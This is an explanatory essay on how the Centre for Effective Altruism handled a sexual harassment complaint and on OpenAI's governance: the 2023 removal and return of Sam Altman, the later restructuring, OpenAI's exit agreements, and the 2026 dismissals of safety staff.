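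In October 2025 the lawyers told Frances that counsel had found harassment. She wanted CEA to keep Riley away from its retreats and from EA Global, the conferences she was responsible for organizing and he did not have to attend. CEA refused. It issued a no-contact order, but the two would still work in the same office and be invited to the same events. Frances says staff suggested "designated walking paths" and assigned meal times. The lawyers also mentioned other measures they could not disclose, so CEA may have disciplined Riley in ways she did not know about. Frances found the arrangement intolerable and resigned.

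EV's boards had treated Cotton-Barratt more strictly, banning him from events, retreats and shared offices for two years. An employer must follow a fair process before it dismisses someone, which may explain why CEA kept Riley on, but attending a conference was not part of his job. The Community Health team routinely kept outsiders away from CEA's events because of complaints, so CEA may have given Riley more access after an external finding of harassment than it would have given an outsider.

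CEA also did not investigate the managers who had received the document. Frances quotes CEA's policy, under which managers had to act on suspected harassment and could be disciplined if they did not. According to Frances, the lawyers said they had wanted to finish quickly for her benefit and thought investigating the managers would cause delay. Nobody had asked her whether she preferred this. Even if speed was the real reason, CEA could have investigated the managers after it had dealt with Riley's conduct.

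### The appeal and the duty to prevent harassment

Frances appealed to the board after she resigned, partly because she wanted written findings directly from an outsider. The board appointed a second investigator, who found that Riley's conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act 2010. He also concluded, in a passage that Frances quotes, that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it at the time Riley wrote and circulated the document.

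The Equality Act covers unwanted conduct that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile environment for them. Ordinary harassment must relate to a protected characteristic such as sex or disability, while sexual harassment is conduct of a sexual nature. Whoever judges a case must consider how the person experienced the conduct, the circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. Because the effect is enough, nobody has to prove that the harasser meant harm. Frances says that people at CEA, especially the lawyers, nevertheless focused on what Riley had intended and took his word for it.

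The first review had considered only ordinary harassment. According to Frances, CEA's lawyers later said they had not applied the test for sexual harassment because she had not specifically asked for it. Few employees would know they had to. The choice also affected the findings the review could make about CEA, because an employer's duty to prevent harassment applies only to sexual harassment.

That duty comes from UK Parliament's *Worker Protection (Amendment of Equality Act 2010) Act 2023* (2023), which requires employers to "take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment" of their employees. Employers previously had no legal obligation to take such steps in advance, according to Public Health Wales' *The Worker Protection Act (Amendment of Equality Act 2010) 2023*. The duty took effect on October 26, 2024, days or weeks before Riley wrote his document, so CEA had little experience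 of the law by then, although it had had a year's notice.

An employee cannot sue over a breach of this duty alone. An employment tribunal that awards compensation for sexual harassment may increase it by up to 25 percent if the employer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harassment. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can also enforce the duty, even if nobody has brought a tribunal claim or suffered harassment.

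Frances concludes that CEA broke the law. The investigator's reported opinion supports her, but it is not a legal ruling. A tribunal is unlikely to settle the question because she later signed an agreement not to bring legal claims. There is no public sign that the EHRC has taken up the case.

CEA told the investigator that its employees were unusually open with their managers and valued candid conversation, but he did not consider this a mitigating factor. He found it hard to understand why none of the managers had recognized that the information was "highly personal and sensitive and therefore inappropriate", even if they did not think of it as sexual harassment. Frances later added in a comment that the investigator had seen no evidence that managers believed sexual harassment was taking place and turned a blind eye. She agreed, and blamed negligence and ignorance. This looks more like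 what de Bruin Cardoso calls moral naivety than a cover-up.

### What CEA offered before and after the appeal

The table follows Frances's account. Robinson's reply confirms Riley's departure, the new HR manager and the training.

| | After the first finding, October 2025 | After the appeal, by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Harassment | Sexual harassment, without reasonable steps to prevent it |
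| Riley's position | Kept his job and his access to the office and events, under a no-contact order | Resigned after CEA began a process that led to his departure |
| Apology | Regret that CEA had not responded to the sharing of her personal data | A written apology that named sexual harassment |
| Support for Frances | An offer to pay for a doctor and an occupational health assessment | Compensation, and a lawyer to advise her on the settlement |
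| Prevention | Promises of training for managers and updated policies | A new policy on professional and personal interactions, and an experienced HR manager |
| Right to speak publicly | No agreement yet | A settlement without a confidentiality clause |

The later remedies were much better, but the most important one, Riley's departure, came too late to help Frances at work. She had asked for an office where she would not meet him, but she resigned before he left, so the change benefited her former colleagues instead. She called the apology genuine and said that Robinson was kind on a call and seemed to regret what had happened.

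The settlement was partly in CEA's interest. Frances pointed out that British employers normally pay for an employee's legal advice on such agreements, since she could not have signed one without it. She had also already told a board member that she would sign nothing that stopped her from writing about her experience, so CEA had to accept that condition or risk a tribunal claim. But leaving out a confidentiality clause was still a concession. It surprised her lawyer, and she says CEA never tried to discourage her from writing. The clause would have kept the case secret, because the public learned of the findings about Riley and CEA from Frances. By contrast, Effective Ventures' boards published their own conclusions after the investigation of Cotton-Barratt.

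### Why the outcome changed

Frances does not know why CEA changed its position. She suggested that its leaders may have first learned from the appeal how serious the harassment was, that CEA may have acted because she planned to go public, or that something else may have happened that she never heard about. In her answer to Robinson, she mentioned another possibility, that a senior and respected man in the community had contacted him to express deep concern.

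The first explanation needs qualification, because Robinson and other leaders had read the document and already knew of counsel's finding. The appeal gave them an outsider's judgment that the harassment was sexual and that CEA itself had failed. People can change their minds when an outsider tells them how their conduct looks. The judgment would also have increased CEA's legal risk, so it could have influenced both leaders who cared about Frances and those who mostly cared about a lawsuit.

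The timing does not show why CEA acted. Frances told the board member about her plans a few weeks before the investigator delivered his report. Robinson contacted her on the day the report arrived, and her longer account suggests that by then Riley had left and CEA had hired the HR manager. If so, CEA must have started to act before it had the final report. Its leaders may have been responding to the threat of publicity, but they might equally have learned from the investigator's interviews what he was likely to find.

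Robinson said that legal limits prevented him from answering further questions. One reader replied that no public information could rule out that CEA had acted mainly to protect itself. Another warned against treating silence as a sign of guilt, since individual leaders may owe CEA a duty of confidentiality that stops them from defending themselves. Both readers are right. CEA could perhaps answer part of the question, without revealing anything about the document, by saying when it began the process that led to Riley's resignation.

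Outsiders cannot tell what Riley complained about, whether CEA disciplined him before he left, or whether any manager faced consequences. They also cannot compare the passages Frances quoted with the rest of the report. Frances formally requested all the personal data CEA held on her, and CEA had to answer by March 8, 2026. Even a full answer would not make the document or the report public.

### What the earlier reforms missed

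After the Cotton-Barratt case, the Community Health team made sure more than one person saw most complaints. Riley's document reached several senior people at once, and HR and the lawyers had it too, but this did not help. Frances described "a strange amount of deference" to the lawyers and top executives. When several people receive the same alarming document, each can assume someone else is dealing with it, and the chief executive's silence makes that easier to believe.

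The reforms also did little to protect the CEA employee who told Frances about the document. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* had listed improved whistleblowing policies, but the employee, who was troubled by the document, thought she would get into trouble if HR knew she had mentioned it. She told Frances in secret instead of reporting it. Without her, Frances would probably never have been able to complain, and Robinson's reply did not discuss this.

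The Community Health team did better. It seems to have tried to help as soon as Frances contacted it, which may suggest that its reforms had worked. But the team had chosen to remain part of CEA, so CEA could tell it to stand aside. For a complaint about CEA's own leaders, neither HR nor Community Health was the independent body that the workers interviewed by Corbett and colleagues wanted. In September 2025, CEA's website listed Robinson as chief executive of both CEA and EV's American charity. After he had received the document and done nothing, the board was the obvious place to go, but Frances reached it only after a first investigation and her resignation.

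This one case shows that the revised anti-harassment policy was not enough. It cannot show that the reforms failed in general, since CEA may have handled other complaints well without anyone hearing of them. Frances wrote that "if a prior policy update wasn’t sufficient, perhaps policies aren’t the problem." The old rules already required managers to act, and new ones will make little difference if managers again fail to see that a document like this is their concern.

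### After March 2026

In his reply, Robinson said CEA had begun several kinds of training that the investigator had recommended and planned to hire more people. He called it "naive" to think that ordinary HR training would solve everything and said CEA needed a culture in which staff took more responsibility for preventing harassment. Frances welcomed the HR manager's experience with investigations. One reader noted that hiring an outside professional would help only if inexperience had caused the failure, and asked how much experience outside EA the HR team already had, which CEA has not stated.

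Some readers thought the leaders involved should resign. Robinson was still CEA's chief executive later in the year, when he criticized Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison. He made no second statement about Frances's case in his forum comments up to early November 2026. CEA does not appear to have published figures on complaints or an outside assessment of its new measures, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff would now respond differently.

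The law has since become stricter. Employers have had to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment since October 30, 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action to tackle harassment at work* (2026). *Sexual harassment*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, explains that an employer may no longer take some reasonable steps and omit others. The steps must also cover the whole organization, not just people involved in an earlier incident. What is reasonable still depends on an employer's size and work, so CEA does not have to do everything a large company does. The UK government's *Preventing workplace sexual harassment* adds that ministers can now issue regulations listing particular steps. The new standard does not change how anyone should judge CEA's conduct in 2024, but it would apply to a similar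 incident now.

CEA's handling of the case may also have discouraged people from telling it about misconduct elsewhere. One anonymous commenter claimed to know of similar or worse incidents in effective altruism, AI safety and the rationalist community, and said they had planned to report them to CEA but no longer would. Frances wrote that many women had told her about harassment they had not reported to Community Health. Both statements are unverified, and Frances's does not show why the women did not report. But if other people reacted as the commenter did, Community Health would receive fewer complaints even without a decline in harassment.

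Frances has since started collecting such reports herself, with two others who work in AI safety and effective altruism. Their October 2026 paper, *Discrimination in AI safety*, offered confidential calls to people who wanted to describe harassment or discrimination. The three plan to draw up recommendations on matters such as conflicts of interest and support for people who complain. They will then ask funders, including Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to make minimum standards a condition of their grants. Voluntary reports cannot show how common harassment is, and the organizers will need a fair way to handle accusations against people who have not had a chance to reply. But funders could require grantees to let an outsider handle complaints about their leaders, an option CEA's staff did not have in 2024.

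## OpenAI's board and the removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors heard complaints about their chief executive, Sam Altman, directly from some of his closest colleagues, whereas at CEA a complaint about senior staff reached the board only after the person who made it had resigned. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and they did so on November 17, 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

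### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, whose investors had no say in who ran it. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members. By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. Removing Altman from the board took four votes, so everyone except Altman and Brockman had to agree.

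The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their ability to do their job. It gave no examples. Brockman chaired the board but did not know about the meeting beforehand, according to Fortune (2023). The other directors removed him from the board shortly after they fired Altman, and he quit the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and soon tried to rehire both men. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

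The company gave employees a confusing explanation. In a statement quoted in another Fortune article (2023), it told them that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communications, not from "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". By Monday, November 20, hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the board to resign. Many held stakes in the business and could have lost a lot of money if it collapsed, but they also had little reason to side with directors who would not tell them what Altman had done.

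Investors had no vote, but OpenAI depended on their money. Microsoft had invested or committed at least $13 billion by 2025, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). During the crisis, Microsoft was prepared to hire OpenAI's staff. Altman later thanked its executives, who he said "were ready to welcome all of us" if he could not return. Microsoft's willingness to hire them made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could go together and keep working with Altman. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with few employees.

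Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. OpenAI announced that the two new directors were Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

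### What directors and executives said under oath

Many of the details became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing AI business, sued the company in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves, and he wanted Altman removed. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to present Altman's critics, but those critics testified under oath, and few of them had worked for Musk.

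Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the directors' request, he put this evidence into a 52-page memo, which also accused Altman of undermining executives and setting them against one another. He confirmed in an October 2025 deposition that he had sent the memo only to the independent directors (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear" (quoted by the Marketing AI Institute). Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest.

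Toner said the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single event. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that she described problems with Altman's honesty and candor, and his resistance to oversight. Her most concrete example was that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, said that directors had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her support for Toner's account carries less weight. Altman answered the broader charge by saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

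The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting on McCauley's recorded testimony, says she joined the board in 2018 because she thought the nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors. The structure could work only if executives kept the directors informed, and she said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She also said the directors had heard secondhand that he and Brockman were phoning employees after the firing to complain of "an evil coup". Under cross-examination, Altman denied that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

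Murati's testimony helps explain why the board failed. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. Altman's denial covered her testimony too. But Murati had wanted him to remain chief executive, and she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing sides. Two of the executives who had complained most about Altman therefore helped bring him back, though neither had decided that their complaints were wrong.

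The witnesses disagreed on some points. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that other directors had supported a merger with Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, during the crisis. Toner publicly disputed this and said she had not arranged the board's call with Anthropic. The disagreement shows that testimony from the directors' side needs checking as much as anyone else's, though it does not bear on Altman's conduct and may simply reflect different memories of a chaotic weekend.

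Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that Altman admitted to an indirect stake through the startup incubator Y Combinator. This admission does not establish that he intended to mislead the Senate. Altman's lawyers accused Molo of presenting "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The House Oversight Committee has since opened an inquiry based on allegations from the trial.

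Molo also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That standard is sensible, but Schizer was asked to assume that Molo's version was true, so his opinion is not evidence that it was. Altman denied being dishonest.

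Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without a ruling on any of this. On May 18, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the case ended before jurors could consider its merits. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Even a verdict on the merits would mainly have concerned Musk's donations and the promises made to him, so it might not have settled whether Altman misled his directors in 2023.

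### The WilmerHale review

The closest thing to a neutral judgment on the firing is a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee of the new board, interviewed several firms and hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, to examine the events surrounding the removal of Altman and Brockman. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs but not the report.

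According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and their reasons for it. The directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and had not expected to destabilize the company. But they had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The special committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire him, and the board expressed full confidence in him and Brockman. Altman rejoined the board.

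The summary does not address whether Altman had misled the board. A statement can accurately give the directors' reasons even if they were mistaken about him. Conduct that did not require his removal may still have justified it, which is compatible with the finding about the board's discretion. Taylor told reporters that there had been "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). The remark seems to imply that neither side was to blame, which the published findings don't establish. EV's published summary of the Mintz investigation had a similar gap.

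WilmerHale also found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman's defenders can fairly cite this against the popular theory that the board was trying to stop a dangerous invention. The finding is less reassuring about oversight, because directors who cannot trust their chief executive cannot tell whether a product is safe when most of what they know about it comes from him and his staff. McCauley said the board's doubts mattered because the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

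The committee's independence was limited because Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and the review they oversaw might have concluded that the deal was a mistake. Altman had also thanked them for their help during the crisis. Leaving D'Angelo off the committee did avoid having someone who had voted for the firing help judge it, and no available director was free of all connection to the dispute. Publishing the report, with redactions to protect witnesses, would have let outsiders judge whether this conflict of interest had affected the review.

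When the review ended, OpenAI added three directors with experience of running large organizations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Stubben and Welch's research suggests that hotlines can be useful, but one would have made little difference in 2023, because the board had already heard from senior executives. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left after OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024, testified that she had worried about the new directors because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

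### The New Yorker investigation

Shortly before the trial, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word article about Altman in *The New Yorker*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that former insiders and people at board level described Altman to the two writers as deceptive and manipulative, and that some thought him too untrustworthy to oversee such powerful technology. These are allegations, and Altman contradicted the same general charge under oath a few weeks later.

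The article extended the question of Altman's honesty beyond OpenAI's board. The podcast interview *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) covered how Altman presents OpenAI's products to investors, the public, regulators and world leaders. If he were unreliable with his own directors, these audiences would be worse off, because they can demand even less information from him. But someone can be evasive with a board he considers hostile and accurate with a regulator, so the directors' complaints alone don't show that he misled anyone else.

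The article and the trial should not count as independent confirmations, because both relied on former insiders and directors describing many of the same events. Sutskever had also already confirmed his memo under oath in October 2025. The trial is the better source on the board's reasons because its witnesses were named and OpenAI's lawyers could question them.

### What the nonprofit can do now

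In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review two months earlier. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and the company agreed in May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions on which the attorneys general dropped their objections.

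Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes the result as much better than OpenAI's first proposal but weaker than the structure it replaced. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, relays an analysis by Schizer, Musk's expert, which found that the company's new bylaws make it harder to fire the chief executive. Neither attorney general's list includes this important change. The table compares the two structures.

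| Power | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing the chief executive | A majority of the nonprofit's board | Two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, according to Schizer |
| Removing company directors | The nonprofit controlled the business directly | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders, who can remove up to a third of the board in a year |
| Safety and security decisions | The mission came before profit | The mission is the only permitted consideration |
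| Other business decisions | The mission came before profit | Directors may also weigh shareholders' interests |
| Control of artificial general intelligence | OpenAI reserved it for the nonprofit | The nonprofit has no special right to it |
| Attorneys general | General authority over charities | Also specific commitments, regular meetings and advance notice of some changes |

The Foundation's safety committee has the most useful of these powers. It can require safeguards or stop a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk tests. The agreement with California also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. But OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 document that defines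 the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions need its approval.

The attorneys general can also watch for attempts to weaken this arrangement. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission or who controls it, and the state can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI's executives must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. These checks are stronger than any that people outside OpenAI had in 2023, but they depend on officials who also supervise every other charity in their state.

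### Whether a board could act today

Firing Altman would now be harder on paper. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's board consists of Altman and nine directors who are not employees, and that five of the nine want to dismiss him. Five is a majority of the nine, but the reported rule requires six. The five could instead try to use the Foundation's power to replace company directors. If the Foundation's board consisted of the same ten people plus Kolter and the second Foundation-only director that the attorneys general required, a simple majority would be seven of twelve, which the five would reach if those two joined them. This is why it matters that some Foundation directors stay off the company's board.

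Such a maneuver would take longer than the vote in 2023 and give staff and investors more time to organize against it. They would also have more at stake, since by May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Shareholders can now also remove some directors by a two-thirds vote, although the Foundation's stake makes that difficult without its support. In May 2025 Axios judged that a repeat of 2023 was possible in theory but extremely unlikely in practice, because Altman had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board. The attorneys general added their conditions later, but those conditions left most of the directors in place.

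The case for optimism rests on the safety committee, which can delay a model's release. That is a much smaller step than removing a chief executive, and employees are unlikely to threaten mass resignation over a few weeks' wait. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that the committee had met no resistance when it formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. These delays are partial evidence against the view of Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays lasted or how much they cost, so they don't show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a product on which the company's finances depended.

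Critics also doubt that the nonprofit has the people to use its powers. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that it had any staff of its own. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses that are major OpenAI customers. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which gives it a financial reason to favor speed. This does not prove that any director has put money before safety, and OpenAI maintains that the Foundation controls the company.

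The reforms do less to address the problem the 2023 directors said they had. Kolter's right to the same information as the company's directors helps only if executives give those directors accurate information. If they did not, a committee without its own staff would have to find out from an employee, much as the old board relied on Sutskever. It could then ask the attorneys general for help, which the old board is not known to have done.

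Directors could also prepare better than their predecessors did. In *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, experts told Atkins (2026) that poor governance was a more likely cause of the failed removal than bad legal advice, which some trial testimony had blamed. The board had a long memo but no outside investigation, and its interim chief executive had not agreed to defend its decision. It could have hired investigators while Altman took a leave of absence, and given him a chance to answer the accusations. The directors feared that he would use any warning to defeat them, as Pace had feared that Nonlinear would pressure his sources. The speed of Altman's return suggests that their fear was reasonable, but secrecy left them unable to persuade the people whose support they needed. An investigation might have failed too, but employees could have read its findings before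 choosing a side.

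## OpenAI's exit agreements and staff who raise safety concerns

OpenAI's directors learned what some executives thought of Altman because those executives chose to tell them. Outsiders, who cannot attend the company's meetings or inspect its records, rely even more on its staff for information. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and its documents let it take back vested equity from those who refused.

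### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. The units vested over several years, and people who leave a company normally keep whatever has vested. But in May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's documents let the company reduce a departing employee's vested units to nothing unless the employee signed a release within 60 days. The release contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and barred anyone who signed from revealing that the clause existed.

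The equity threat made refusing very expensive. The secrecy term hid the reason for former employees' silence, so outsiders could easily mistake that silence for approval. The documents also let OpenAI exclude people from tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company sell their equity to investors. Anyone excluded would still own their equity but might have no way to turn it into cash.

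Suppose, for illustration, that an employee earns $300,000 a year and receives units worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after two and a half years, $2.5 million has vested and she loses the other $1.5 million. An ordinary severance agreement might offer her two months' pay, or $50,000, in return for a promise not to criticize the company. If she refused, she would miss out on only that payment. Under OpenAI's terms, she stood to lose the $2.5 million she had already earned if she refused to sign. If she signed and then criticized the company years later, she could still lose any units she had not sold.

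The threat could work even if she thought OpenAI was unlikely to carry it out. At a one-in-ten chance, refusing would still cost her $250,000 on average.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly advanced AI faced a "chilling effect". He also said the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

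### The apology and the complaint to the SEC

Altman wrote on X on May 18, 2024, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign an exit agreement. He said that the provision allowing it should never have been in the company's documents, that he had not known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI this power. The signature makes him responsible for the terms, but it does not prove that he knew about them, because chief executives sign many long documents that they have not read closely.

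Within days OpenAI apologized to former employees and told them it would not cancel their units. It also released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Former employees still had to keep the company's secrets, so they could now call OpenAI careless but might not be able to reveal their evidence.

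In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the SEC, the US securities regulator. They alleged that its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from stopping people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. The complaint remains an allegation, and the SEC seldom confirms or denies investigations. The complaint was legally more serious than the dispute over public criticism, because a company has no legitimate interest in keeping evidence from a regulator, while it does have some in protecting its reputation.

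### The "Right to Warn" letter and Anthropic's severance terms

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared came from acts that were still legal.

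The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks or withhold equity to punish it. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They would support open criticism by staff, as long as staff protected trade secrets. They also would not retaliate against people who made confidential information public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

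The fourth request is the most contentious because someone has to decide when the other channels have failed. If the employee decides, a company could lose valuable secrets through one person's poor judgment, but if the company decides, the promise gives employees little protection. An independent organization that could receive confidential information, as the second request proposed, would avoid some of these disputes.

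Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. Habryka of Lightcone wrote on LessWrong in mid-2024 that the company had asked at least some employees to sign such clauses and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July that the company had never tied the clauses to vested equity, but admitted that it had routinely put them in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the clauses since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. He said he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. These terms put much less pressure on employees than OpenAI's, since those who refused lost only severance pay. Still, a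 company with a safety mission had adopted a standard corporate clause without noticing, or at least without fixing, the conflict with that mission.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Removing the clauses helped people who had already left. Current employees of AI companies can still lose their jobs. In 2026, several departures from OpenAI led to disputes about why people had left.

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

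Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern and note that OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections. The timing fits retaliation, but it also fits OpenAI's explanation, because an executive can object to a product and face an unrelated complaint in the same month. Better evidence would include when the male employee complained, who investigated, whether the people she had criticized took part in the decision, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints, but none of this is public. Sayidali and colleagues make a stronger point when they add that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that coworkers will draw their own conclusions. Koch also founded a whistleblower support group, AIWI, so their article is advocacy as well as analysis.

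### Three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes the company as saying its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and gave their own explanations on social media.

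Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation of July's Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

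Wang, a program manager, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department did not remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. This explains why she had access, but OpenAI has not said publicly what it thinks she did with it.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still follow what a model is doing and why. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the trio's statement that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required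 a high degree of trust.

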